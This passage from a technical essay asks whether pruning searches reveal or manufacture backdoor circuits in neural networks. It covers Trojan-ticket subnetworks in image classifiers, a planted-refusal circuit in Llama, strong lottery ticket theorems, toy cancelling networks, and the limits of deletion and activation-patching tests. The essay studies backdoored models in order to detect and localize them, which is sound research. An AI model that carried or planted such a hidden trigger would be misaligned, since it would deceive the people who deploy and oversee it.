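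Their method attaches an adjustable number to every weight. Each number starts at 0.01, and the mask removes a weight when its number drops below 0.005. The search therefore starts with the complete network and removes weights when that helps with the new task. Mallya and colleagues also trained a new final layer, since the new tasks have different classes. The results are therefore not due to the mask alone, but they also report what the new layer achieves without a mask, which shows how much the mask adds. The table gives error rates for VGG-16, a large image classifier.

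| New task | Error: new final layer only | Error: new final layer and mask | Error: all weights retrained | Weights the mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.5% | 21.0% | 21.3% | 14.1% |
| Car models | 54.7% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Flower species | 20.0% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Artists of paintings | 49.5% | 29.9% | 29.8% | 34.1% |
| Objects in sketches | 58.5% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 27.2% |

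For cars, deleting about a sixth of the weights cut the error from 54.7% to 11.9%, slightly below the error from retraining the whole network. In two deeper architectures, full retraining was better by about one or two percentage points on most tasks and by four to six on the paintings.

The masks apparently built these abilities from features that the network had learned from ImageNet, which contains pictures of animals, plants and cars. When Mallya and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 with random weights, the error rates were far higher: 77.8% for cars instead of 10.4%, and 43.8% for sketches instead of 20.1%. Some of the features the network had learned to detect were useful for telling one painter from another, even though it had never learned to do that.

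This supports both sides of the argument about backdoors. A subnetwork cut from a trained network partly reflects what that network learned. But trained weights are also much better material for a mask search than random ones, so the search can more easily build a function the network never learned.

### Thousands of tasks in one network

A network trained on one task and then on another tends to forget the first. To prevent this, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, kept the weights of a single random network fixed and learned a new mask for each of many tasks. Because the weights never changed, learning a new task could not erase an earlier one.

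In one experiment, ImageNet's 1,000 classes were divided into 100 tasks of ten classes each. One randomly weighted ResNet-50 with a different mask for each task averaged 89.6% accuracy. Training a separate network for each task gave 92.6% but took about fifty times as much storage.

For a larger test, they made 2,500 versions of MNIST, each shuffling the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. Their network had two hidden layers and roughly 315,000 weights, slightly more than the ResNet-20s that Chen and colleagues backdoored. It learned all 2,500 tasks, one mask at a time. Its accuracy was 94.9% in a comparison with other methods on 250 shuffles.

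The images had no label saying which shuffle they came from. To choose a mask, Wortsman and colleagues ran the network with an average of all the masks and calculated which one would make the output most confident if they gave it more weight. They then used that mask alone. This works less well on harder and more varied tasks, where the wrong mask can also produce a confident answer.

Without a mask, a random network can't read digits under any shuffle. Yet it contains a subnetwork that reads them under the 1,714th shuffle, and subnetworks for the other 2,499 tasks. It contains these only in the sense that a bag of Scrabble tiles contains the words you can spell with it, so their existence doesn't show that the network has a mechanism for any of the tasks.

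A computer can regenerate the random weights from a single number, the seed of its random number generator, so Wortsman and colleagues store only the seed and the masks. Everything that distinguishes one task from another must therefore be in the masks, which came from the search.

If a network can contain subnetworks for thousands of tasks it doesn't perform, then finding a subnetwork that responds to a trigger is not enough to show that the full network uses that subnetwork, or even that the full network responds to the trigger. The finding is evidence only to the extent that the same search would have failed on a network with no backdoor, which is why researchers run mask searches on random networks as a control.

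### Why random networks contain so many functions

In an informal argument, Ramanujan and colleagues suppose that each of a network's $S$ subnetworks has a tiny probability $q$ of being close enough to a good trained network. The probability that none is good enough is then $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider and $S$ grows. This treats the subnetworks as independent, but they share most of their weights, so a real proof has to work differently.

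Researchers call the claim that needs proving the *strong* lottery ticket hypothesis, because the subnetwork has to work without any training. The theorems begin with a target network $f$, which can have any weights within certain limits. It could be a digit classifier or a detector for a 5-by-5 patch. They then say how large a random network $g$ must be so that, with high probability, some mask turns it into a subnetwork $g_m$ with

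$$\sup_{\lVert x \rVert \le 1} \lVert f(x) - g_m(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

The subnetwork's output differs from the target's by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input of limited size, including inputs not used in the search.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof. It imitates one target weight $w$ with a path through an extra layer of random neurons. The path multiplies the signal by the product of two random weights. With enough paths, one of these products will be close to $w$, and the mask keeps that path and removes the others. Each layer of the target needs an extra layer in the random network, so the random network is twice as deep as the target.

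The neurons in these networks apply the ReLU function, $\sigma(a) = \max(a, 0)$, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a single path would work only for inputs of one sign. Malach and colleagues therefore use two paths for each weight, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, based on the identity $wx = \sigma(wx) - \sigma(-wx)$.

If the mask keeps only the single path that comes closest to the target, making the error ten times smaller takes at least ten times as many paths to choose from. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) achieves the same accuracy with far fewer by keeping several paths and adding their contributions.

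Suppose the target weight is 0.37, and six random paths connect the input to the output and multiply it by

$$0.62,\quad -0.41,\quad 0.17,\quad -0.88,\quad 0.93,\quad 0.29.$$

Without a mask, the six contributions add up to 0.72, while the target is 0.37. The closest single contribution is 0.29, which misses by 0.08. Keeping the first three gives $0.62 - 0.41 + 0.17 = 0.38$, which misses by only 0.01. If the target were −0.37, the mask could keep the second, fourth and fifth, which gives $-0.41 - 0.88 + 0.93 = -0.36$. Different masks can therefore make the same six numbers approximate either a weight or its negative, even though the unmasked network approximates neither.

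Six numbers have 64 subsets, and every additional number doubles the count. Twenty numbers have more than a million. Since the sums all fall within a fairly narrow range, the gaps between them shrink very quickly. Pensia and colleagues rely on a precise version of this, which George Lueker proved in 1998. Draw $n$ numbers uniformly at random between −1 and 1, where

$$n \ge C \log \frac{2}{\min(\varepsilon, \delta)}$$

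and $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, *every* target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within $\varepsilon$ of the sum of some subset. Because of the logarithm, making the error ten times smaller only requires a fixed number of extra random weights.

In *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) independently reached a logarithmic bound by building each weight from pieces of decreasing size, much like binary digits. For example, $1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375$ is close to 0.37. They draw the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero, so small pieces are easy to find. They also drop some of the limits that Malach and colleagues placed on the target network, though the random network must then be larger if the target is deep.

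For a target with $l$ layers of $d$ neurons, the theorems require random networks of very different widths. The table follows Pensia and colleagues' comparison of the three results, omits constants and minor factors, and sets the allowed chance of failure equal to $\varepsilon$.

| Proof | Width of the random network | Example: $d=100$, $l=2$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | $d^5 l^2 / \varepsilon^2$ | 400 trillion |
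| Orseau and colleagues | $d^2 \log(dl/\varepsilon)$ | 100,000 |
| Pensia and colleagues | $d \log(dl/\varepsilon)$ | 1,000 |

A random network about ten times as wide as its target is practical to build, although the actual width required depends on the constant missing from the bound. Pensia and colleagues also show that their bound is nearly optimal for two-layer networks. A network with $N$ weights has at most $2^N$ subnetworks, and every possible target must have one close to it, so $N$ can't be too small.

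Their theorem also shows that, with high probability, a single random network contains a good imitation of every network of the given size whose weights stay within the limits. This is the theoretical counterpart of what Wortsman and colleagues found with 2,500 tasks. If the targets include a detector for the attacker's patch, they also include detectors for patches that no attacker ever used.

To test the idea, Pensia and colleagues trained a network with 397,000 weights on MNIST and replaced every weight with a sum of random numbers. They used about 3.7 million random numbers, a little over nine per weight. The accuracy stayed at 97.19%.

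### Transformers and low-precision weights

The early proofs cover simple, fully connected networks, and later ones cover convolutional networks. Language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism has a different structure. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to transformers.

Attention determines how much each word in a text draws on each other word. It multiplies one word's representation by a "query" matrix and the other's by a "key" matrix, then compares the results. Otsuka and colleagues noticed that only the product of the two matrices affects this comparison. The earlier proofs needed two random matrices in a row to imitate one target matrix, and attention already has them, so it needs no extra layer. The number of hidden dimensions the random network needs again grows only logarithmically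 with the required accuracy. In a small synthetic test, roughly every 12 extra dimensions halved the error.

Otsuka and colleagues' theorem leaves out normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside practical transformers. But they also ran edge-popup on randomly initialized GPT-2 models, which have these layers, and trained the masks to predict Wikipedia text. The masked models came close to the performance of trained ones, especially after the researchers made the random query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, as their proof suggested. A mask search on a language model can therefore create considerable ability too.

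Many networks now store their weights at low precision, so each weight can take only a limited number of values. A subset of random weights can then match a target weight exactly. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) gives a single set of bounds that covers both exact and approximate matches. It also reports that solving the subset-sum problems for a network with 25 million 8-bit weights, about the size of a ResNet-50, took 33 minutes on an ordinary processor. In 2020, Pensia and colleagues needed 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores for 397,000 weights, though at a different precision.

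### How far the theorems reach

The fast searches start with the target network's weights and copy them one at a time, an advantage that a researcher looking for a backdoor circuit lacks. The proofs also assume that someone can pick the best mask, which Orseau and colleagues call an "oracle". A researcher who has only images and labels must find the mask by trial and error. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best mask for every kind of data.

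The worst-case difficulty of finding the best mask is less of an obstacle in practice. Malach and colleagues derive it from the worst-case difficulty of training a small network, yet people train networks successfully all the time. The experiments with edge-popup suggest that gradient descent likewise often finds a very good mask, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

A more serious limit is that the theorems assume the mask can be chosen freely from all possible masks. Magnitude pruning doesn't allow this, since the sizes of the weights determine the mask. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters. On the untrained MNIST network, the mask based on weight size gave nearly 40% accuracy, while the learned mask gave 95.3%. The objection therefore applies most directly to learned masks. Whether it also applies to the Trojan tickets, which came mostly from magnitude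 pruning with retraining, depends on what the retraining could have added.

Removing whole neurons is also more restrictive than removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues prove that, in random networks with one hidden layer, choosing which neurons to keep is about as powerful as training only the final layer. Choosing neurons can't efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron, whereas choosing individual weights can. This is modest evidence that Yu and colleagues' masks, which removed whole neurons, didn't create the circuit they found in Llama. The evidence is only modest because Llama is a deep, trained network whose neurons already compute useful things.

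The size of the subnetwork also matters. In the construction of Malach and colleagues, the subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor, but the random network has to be enormous. The subset-sum proofs need only a much smaller random network, but they put no useful limit on how many weights the mask keeps. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) addresses this by studying subsets of a fixed size. Fixing the size makes it harder to match the target. If the mask can keep only two of the six numbers above, there are 15 choices instead of 64, and the best one, $0.17 + 0.29 = 0.46$, misses 0.37 by 0.09.

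None of this establishes that a subnetwork of 135 weights, the size of the smallest Trojan ticket, is large enough to detect a patch. In the proofs, at least one random path imitates each target weight, so a subnetwork that small could copy only a tiny target network. The experiments on random networks don't establish it either, because they kept a much larger share of the weights than the Trojan ticket's 0.05%. Zhou and colleagues' learned masks kept at least 11%, and Ramanujan and colleagues went no lower than 10% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already falling.

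## When does a dense network compute a backdoor in particular parameters?

A mask search *can* create a function that the full network never had, but this doesn't mean that it did so in any particular backdoored network. To see where the inference from subnetwork to dense network might fail, we need the premises that its short version leaves out:

1. The subnetwork responds to the trigger.
2. The subnetwork's weights have the values they had in the dense network.
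3. If part of a network produces a behaviour by itself, then the whole network uses that part to produce the behaviour.

Conclusion: the dense network computes the backdoor in the weights that the mask kept.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Researchers can test directly whether a subnetwork responds to the trigger. The pruning procedure determines whether the subnetwork keeps the dense network's weights. Chen and colleagues retrained their Trojan tickets, so the tickets' weights almost certainly differ from the dense network's. The Llama circuit that Yu and colleagues found without retraining keeps the dense network's weights.

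The argument mostly depends on its remaining step, which is that if a subnetwork works by itself, the whole network uses it. The 2,500 subnetworks in Wortsman and colleagues' random network showed that this isn't always true. But it might still hold for most trained networks with a backdoor, so it's worth working out what makes it fail.

### Four toy networks

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of a few units to get a single number, the logit for the target class. It assigns an image to that class if the logit is above 2. Its units can detect two features:

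- $v$ is 1 if the image contains the attacker's exact trigger, and 0 otherwise.
- $u$ is 1 if the image has any bright corner, and 0 otherwise.

The trigger is a bright patch in a corner, so a triggered image has both features and a plain image has neither. Every network below gives a plain image a logit of 0.

The table shows what happens to a triggered image after pruning each network down to one unit, and after deleting only that unit.

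| Network | Logit | Unit kept | Dense network | Kept unit alone | Network without that unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one path | 4v | 4v | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B: two copies | 4v + 4v | one 4v | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C: cancelling paths | 4u − 4u | +4u | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| D: cancelling paths and a detector | 4u − 4u + 4v | +4u | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In all four networks, the unit kept after pruning sends triggered images to the target class and has the same weight as in the dense network. The only inference that can fail here is that the whole network uses the unit because the unit works by itself. That inference is correct in A, where the unit is the whole backdoor.

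In B, the dense network computes the backdoor in the kept unit, but not only there, because it also has a spare. The backdoor therefore still works after a defender deletes the kept unit. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

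Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, they had hoped to find the necessary and sufficient regions for a task by combining studies of brain damage with recordings of brain activity, but had to give up because different brain systems can produce the same behaviour.

Perfect redundancy may be rare in neural networks. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, where parallel causes usually add to each other's effects. They also add in B, where deleting one copy halves the logit from 8 to 4. The attack success rate doesn't show this because it only records whether the logit is above 2. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend continuous measures over thresholded ones when looking for the parts involved in a behaviour. Backup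 parts that become active only when the main part fails are harder to notice. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Parts that do more than the whole

C has no backdoor, because its two units cancel on every image and the trigger has no effect. Pruning removes the negative unit and leaves a subnetwork with a backdoor, which sends triggered images to the target class. Real networks can also show a backdoor only after pruning. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with image classifiers, and *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it with harmful behaviour in language models.

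The toy neuron from the beginning had a milder version of the same problem, because its learned mask strengthened the response by deleting an opposing weight.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study experiments that copy part of a language model's internal state from one input's run into another's, then measure how far the output moves. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying separate (orthogonal) parts add up to the effect of copying the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as the −4u unit does in C.

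Searches that reward a large effect favour parts of a network that change its answer more than replacing the whole input does. In one test on movie reviews, a learned part of a small model's state moved its answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed the search's objective from maximising the effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole input, which removed most of the excess.

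Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found what looks like a real case of C in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to finish sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. According to earlier work, one of the model's layers contributed little to this task. Makelov and colleagues searched that layer for information about the order of the names. Copying in the layer's activity from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should have weakened the model's preference for the right name, but strengthened it by 8%. When they instead copied only the activity along a single direction in the layer, which they found by gradient descent, the preference weakened by 46.7%.

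In their explanation, this direction mixes two components. The first varies with the order of the names but doesn't affect the output, while the second can change the output but normally hardly varies. Copying activity along this direction uses the variation in the first component to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to separating two effects that normally cancel. When they left out the first component, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute the interpretation.

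A part can have a larger effect than the whole without being an illusion. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, that had a larger effect than the full stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Most of that effect remained (127.5%) after the direction's inert component was removed, so they concluded that the model does use this direction. A stronger response in a subnetwork than in the dense network therefore doesn't by itself prove that the search created the response, and further tests are needed.

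In D, the comparison doesn't reveal the problem, because the kept unit and the dense network both have a logit of 4 on triggered images.

### Sufficiency and necessity

One way to strengthen the argument is to delete the subnetwork from the dense network and check whether the backdoor disappears. A part is *sufficient in isolation* if it produces the behaviour when everything else is removed, and *necessary* if the dense network loses the behaviour without it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. In B, each copy is sufficient but not necessary. If each copy contributed 1.5 instead of 4, both would be necessary and neither sufficient, because the behaviour requires a total above 2.

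People often blur this difference. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. They judged that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. One common pattern was to find *a* circuit that produces a behaviour and call it *the* circuit.

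Testing for both properties would correctly reject the kept units in B and C. But the kept unit in D passes both tests, and it's still the wrong mechanism. The two bright-corner units cancel on every possible image, so D always gives the same logit as A, and deleting the pair would change no output. The 4v unit makes D respond to the trigger.

The next table compares D's three units. In the last column, the dense network processes a triggered image, but one unit gets the value it would have on an image with an ordinary bright corner and no trigger.

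| Unit in D | Alone, triggered image | Deleted, triggered image | Alone, bright corner without trigger | Triggered image, unit's value from an ordinary bright corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4u | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −4u | −4 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| 4v | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On triggered images, +4u and 4v give the same result when isolated and the same result when deleted. On plain images, both give 0. If researchers test only one unit at a time in these ways, they can tell that +4u is not the real backdoor unit only by using images with a bright corner and no trigger, where the dense network's logit is 0 but the +4u unit gives 4.

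Measuring how often the subnetwork assigns *clean* images to the target class helps only if enough of those images have a bright corner. If 2% of them do, the +4u unit will respond to 100% of triggered images and 2% of clean ones, so it will look like an excellent trigger detector even though it responds to any bright corner.

For a real patch, researchers could test near misses: the same patch with shuffled pixels, a plain white square of the same size, or the patch in a different corner. The dense network might respond to some of these too, so the test is whether the subnetwork responds to the same ones. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of circuits in language models, treats this kind of match with the full model as a separate criterion, *faithfulness*. A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without reproducing it the way the full model does.

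The last column of the table is an example of *activation patching*, which replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input while the rest of the network runs as usual. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to deletion because the researcher can choose exactly what differs between the two inputs. If the replacement comes from a plain image, both $u$ and $v$ change, and +4u still looks necessary. If it comes from an image with an ordinary bright corner, only $v$ changes, and only 4v looks necessary.

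This suggests a more exact version of the claim that a backdoor is in particular weights. Let $f(x)$ be the dense network's logit on image $x$, and $k(x)$ the part of it that comes from the kept weights. Let $x_t$ be a triggered image and $x_0$ a version of the image without the trigger. The kept weights account for the backdoor if

$$k(x_t) - k(x_0) \approx f(x_t) - f(x_0)$$

for *every* suitable choice of $x_0$, including near misses, and if the right-hand side is large enough to change the predicted class. In A, the kept unit supplies all 4 points of the difference. In B it supplies 4 of 8. In C there is no difference to explain. In D the +4u unit supplies 4 of 4 when $x_0$ has a dark corner, but 0 of 4 when $x_0$ has an ordinary bright corner.

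A real network isn't a simple sum, because kept weights in a late layer get some of their inputs from earlier weights that the mask would delete. Researchers therefore have to measure $k$ while the rest of the network is still running. Testing the subnetwork in isolation doesn't measure $k$, no matter how well the subnetwork responds to the trigger.

The choice of inputs also limits what any of these tests can show. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of circuits in simulated nervous systems, treats a circuit's sufficiency as relative to the inputs, the method of removing everything outside the circuit, and the effort put into the search. If a Trojan ticket works on CIFAR-10 photographs with one patch, that shows only that it is sufficient for that patch on those photographs.

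### Does a small circuit settle it?

*Bigram Subnetworks* notes that the complete network is always both sufficient and necessary for its own behaviour. Sufficiency and necessity can therefore localize a behaviour only if the subnetwork is also small.

But a small subnetwork that computes a behavior may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to test every possible subnetwork. They ran each subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Some of these may contain others, since they weren't required to be minimal, but the paper reports that choosing the sparsest still wouldn't single out one explanation.

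In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. At most a few of these can best describe what the network does.

Backdoored networks might offer fewer alternatives than these examples. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network to compute several logic functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A backdoored classifier also computes many things besides the backdoor. Still, given the XOR result, it is risky to assume that the first working subnetwork a search finds is the one the dense network uses.

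### Deletion changes the network too

Deletion can also make an irrelevant part look necessary. Suppose we add a unit to A that outputs 3 on every image, and a constant −3 to cancel it. The unit carries no information about the image, but deleting it leaves the −3 in place, so the logit on triggered images drops from 4 to 1 and the backdoor stops working. Replacing the unit's output with its average value, 3, would leave the backdoor intact.

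Setting a component to zero can therefore disrupt later parts of the network, which may rely on a value that is never zero in normal use. Studies of brain damage have a similar weakness. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses an argument by the neuroscientist Grobstein that damage in one place can alter a distant part of the nervous system, so that circuitry there no longer performs a function it is capable of. An artificial network with fixed weights doesn't reorganize itself over weeks as a brain might, but zeroing a component immediately changes the inputs to later layers.

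In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether each of six published circuits performed as well as its full model, whether the model lost the ability without the circuit, and whether the circuit contained unnecessary connections. The two circuits deliberately built into models passed all three tests. None of the four discovered in trained models passed all three, although they were still much better than random circuits.

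For two of the discovered circuits, Shi and colleagues found that removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This happened when they replaced the removed activity with activity from a similar input, but not when they set it to zero. They conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit by, and they suspect that artifacts of the test data caused the result. Parts that cancel each other out could produce the same pattern. Deleting everything in C leaves the logit at 0, where it was before, while deleting only +4u changes it to −4.

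Isolating a subnetwork is a much larger deletion than any of these. Pruning a network to 0.05% of its weights removes the other 99.95%, including any that offset the effects of the weights that remain. If deleting one unit can give a misleading result, there's no reason to assume that the isolated subnetwork works as it did in the original network.

### The repaired argument

Someone who thinks the backdoor really is in the subnetwork doesn't have to defend the false general rule. They can argue from three pieces of evidence:

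- The subnetwork is small.
- The search that found it was not aimed at the trigger.
- The same search finds nothing similar in comparable networks without the backdoor.

If all of this is true, the best explanation may be that the dense network was already computing the backdoor in those weights. This inference is only as strong as the case against the alternatives, mainly that the search built the response.

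Small size helps because it leaves the search less to build with, but it doesn't rule out cancellation, since a single unit was enough to cause the problem in C and D.

The aim of the search matters more in these two networks. A search that selects for the response to the trigger will always keep +4u rather than −4u in C, and so manufacture a backdoor. Magnitude pruning can't distinguish the two weights, because they are the same size. If it picks one at random, it manufactures a backdoor half the time.

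In D, magnitude pruning would keep each of the three units a third of the time. Two of them respond only to the trigger, and one of those is the real detector, so a successful result would have only an even chance of having kept it. Pruning that doesn't target the backdoor can keep the wrong unit by chance, but it doesn't favor that unit.

A pruning procedure can also optimize for something that isn't part of its pruning rule. For example, magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, but combining it with retraining on poisoned images also optimizes the network's behavior on those images.

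Comparison with networks that have no backdoor is the most useful of the three. Suppose D would have turned out like C if trained without poisoned images, with the cancelling pair but no trigger detector. A search of this clean twin could find the same +4u unit, with the same response to triggered images, so finding that unit in D would be no evidence that D computes its backdoor there. A search of A's clean twin would find nothing. The comparison therefore separates A from D, which isolation and deletion couldn't do with only triggered and plain images.

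Comparing a network with its clean twin can fail if the poisoning itself produced the cancelling pair. A network might first learn to assign any image with a bright corner to the target class, because that's a quick way to fit the poisoned pictures. It would then misclassify clean pictures with bright corners, and training might correct this by adding a −4u unit to cancel the bright-corner unit and a 4v unit to detect the exact patch. The result is D, but its clean twin would have no cancelling pair, so the search would find nothing there. The comparison would support the wrong unit, and near-miss images would still be needed to expose the error.

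*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends combining several kinds of evidence for a circuit: restoring the circuit's activity brings the behaviour back, deleting the circuit destroys the behaviour, replacing the circuit with a simpler one preserves the behaviour, and these results hold on new examples. For D, the new examples would have to include ordinary bright corners.

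Even when the repaired argument succeeds, it supports a weaker conclusion than the original. It makes it likely that the dense network computes the backdoor in these weights, but not that it does so only there. B would pass on all three counts, and a defender who removed the unit would still have a backdoored network.

Neither of the two main examples of sparse backdoor subnetworks meets the condition that the search did not target a particular behavior. Retraining may have created the backdoor response in the Trojan tickets, and the mask search, which rewarded the planted refusal, may have created the one in the Llama circuit.

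## How much could the pruning search have built by itself?

In the supermask experiments, gradient descent could switch each weight on or off separately. In one-shot magnitude pruning, a researcher sets a single number, the size below which weights get deleted. Both methods produce a mask, but a search can't build much if it has almost nothing to adjust. The strength of the supermask objection therefore depends on how much the search can adjust.

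### Counting what each search can adjust

ResNet-20s, the network that yielded the smallest Trojan ticket, has 269,722 parameters if it follows the standard design for small images: 432 weights in the first layer, 267,264 in the next eighteen layers, 640 in the last, 10 biases, and 1,376 scales and shifts in the normalization layers.

Keeping 0.05% of the weights leaves about 135. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and the number of bits needed to single out one set of 135 weights is

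$$\log_2 \binom{270{,}000}{135} \approx 1{,}670.$$

**One-shot magnitude pruning** uses almost none of this freedom. Given the dense network, the threshold determines the whole mask. A researcher who tries 34 thresholds and keeps the best result chooses among 34 masks, which is about five bits of information. The trigger can affect the mask only through the dense network's weights, which is what someone looking for that network's mechanism would want.

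**Scores computed from data**, such as SNIP's, also leave only a threshold to set, but they depend on images and labels. The trigger may still have little influence on them. With 1% poisoning, a random batch of 128 images (the batch size Chen and colleagues use for training) has a 28% chance of containing no triggered images. A researcher could instead compute the scores on triggered images alone, which would favour weights that matter for the attack. Even then, the method scores each weight once, without testing whether the chosen weights work together.

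**A learned mask** is tested at every step of gradient descent. If the search targets triggered inputs, it can use all 1,670 bits to produce the attacker's output. A mask that keeps half the weights has nearly 270,000 bits, so requiring an extremely sparse subnetwork restricts the search a great deal. The search for the Llama circuit is less restricted. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and if Yu and colleagues' masks covered only those, choosing 1.7% of them takes about 57,000 bits.

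Repeated pruning and retraining can adjust the weights as well as the mask. At 32 bits each, the 135 surviving weights can hold up to 4,320 bits. Pruning also usually leaves the normalization layers unpruned. If Chen and colleagues did the same, retraining could adjust ten times as many scales and shifts as surviving weights.

Chen and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes over the data. If every pruning round runs from pass 3 to the end, the roughly 34 rounds needed to reach 0.05% total about 6,700 passes, and each pass includes every poisoned picture.

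This overstates how much training goes into the final weights, because each round rewinds the surviving weights to their early values. Only the mask carries over between rounds, so the last retraining alone sets the final values. But the earlier rounds still shape the mask. Chen and colleagues train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight, so a weight tends to stay large only if the training data keep pushing it up. Each round therefore favours weights that are useful on the poisoned data in the network as pruned so far. When a few hundred weights are left, too few to tell frogs from ships, the most useful ones may not be those that mattered in the dense network.

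| Search | Freedom in the mask | Does training also fit the weights? | How the trigger can influence the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot magnitude pruning | One threshold | Only if retraining follows | Through the dense network's weights |
| Scores from data (SNIP) | One threshold | Only if training follows | Through one calculation on a batch |
| Learned mask | Up to 1,670 bits | No | At every step of the search |
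| Rounds of pruning and retraining | Up to 1,670 bits | Yes, up to 4,320 bits for 135 weights | Through about 34 rounds of retraining |

### Why these numbers are upper limits

The 1,670 bits measure how many masks there are to choose from, not how much of the backdoor the search invented. If the dense network already had a backdoor circuit of 135 weights, writing down its location would also take 1,670 bits. Many of the masks are useless because they leave no path from the image to the output, and gradient descent tries only a tiny fraction of the rest.

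In principle, 1,670 bits give a completely free search enough choices to memorize the whole attack. Suppose each mask made the network label every triggered image at random from ten classes. Getting one image into the target class would then take $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so a search through every mask would be expected to find one that works on about 500 images, which happens to be the number the attacker poisoned.

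A mask that had only memorized those 500 pictures would fail on new ones, but the Trojan ticket reached a 94.49% attack success rate on test images. The ticket could still have learned the patch during retraining, or collapsed to giving nearly the same answer for every image.

The number of masks a search can try is more informative when it is small. Suppose one mask in a thousand happened to respond to the trigger, and magnitude pruning picked masks that had nothing to do with the backdoor. Trying 34 thresholds would then succeed at most 3.4% of the time, while searching all the masks would be practically certain to succeed. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a working subnetwork found by one-shot pruning, but it remains a possible explanation for one found by a free search.

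### Picking the best of many pruned networks

With magnitude pruning, the researcher still has to choose a sparsity level. With the coloured patch, the winning ticket kept 0.05% of the weights. With a grey patch, Chen and colleagues found the peak with less than 0.03% of the weights left, or fewer than about 80. A researcher who searches many levels for a striking result has several chances to find one by luck.

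Suppose that heavy pruning makes a network give the same answer to every image, and that this answer is equally likely to be any of the ten classes. One such network has a 10% chance of landing on the target class and passing for a winning ticket. With five independent tries, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Successive pruning levels are not independent, though. Each mask keeps 80% of the weights in the previous one, the remaining weights restart from the same early values, and the training data don't change. A network that outputs "frog" at one level will probably output "frog" at the next. If all five levels always agreed, they would amount to a single try with a 10% chance, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 41%.

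This is a form of the multiple comparisons problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. Some spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because a standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a deeper version of this problem. When several explanations fit the same data, the chance of finding a false one grows with the number and complexity of the explanations available to the method.

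Chen and colleagues are partly protected against this. They choose the sparsity level by the Trojan score, which doesn't use the trigger, so 94.49% isn't simply the best of 34 attack success rates. But they judge the score by whether it picks out the peak in attack success. It would be cleaner to fix the level using one training run and measure attack success at that level in several others.

Plotting attack success against sparsity over the full range would also help distinguish the two cases. If pruning uncovers a circuit, the attack should succeed at every sparsity level until pruning cuts into the circuit, and fail at every level after that. Attack success that comes from chance collapses should appear as isolated spikes.

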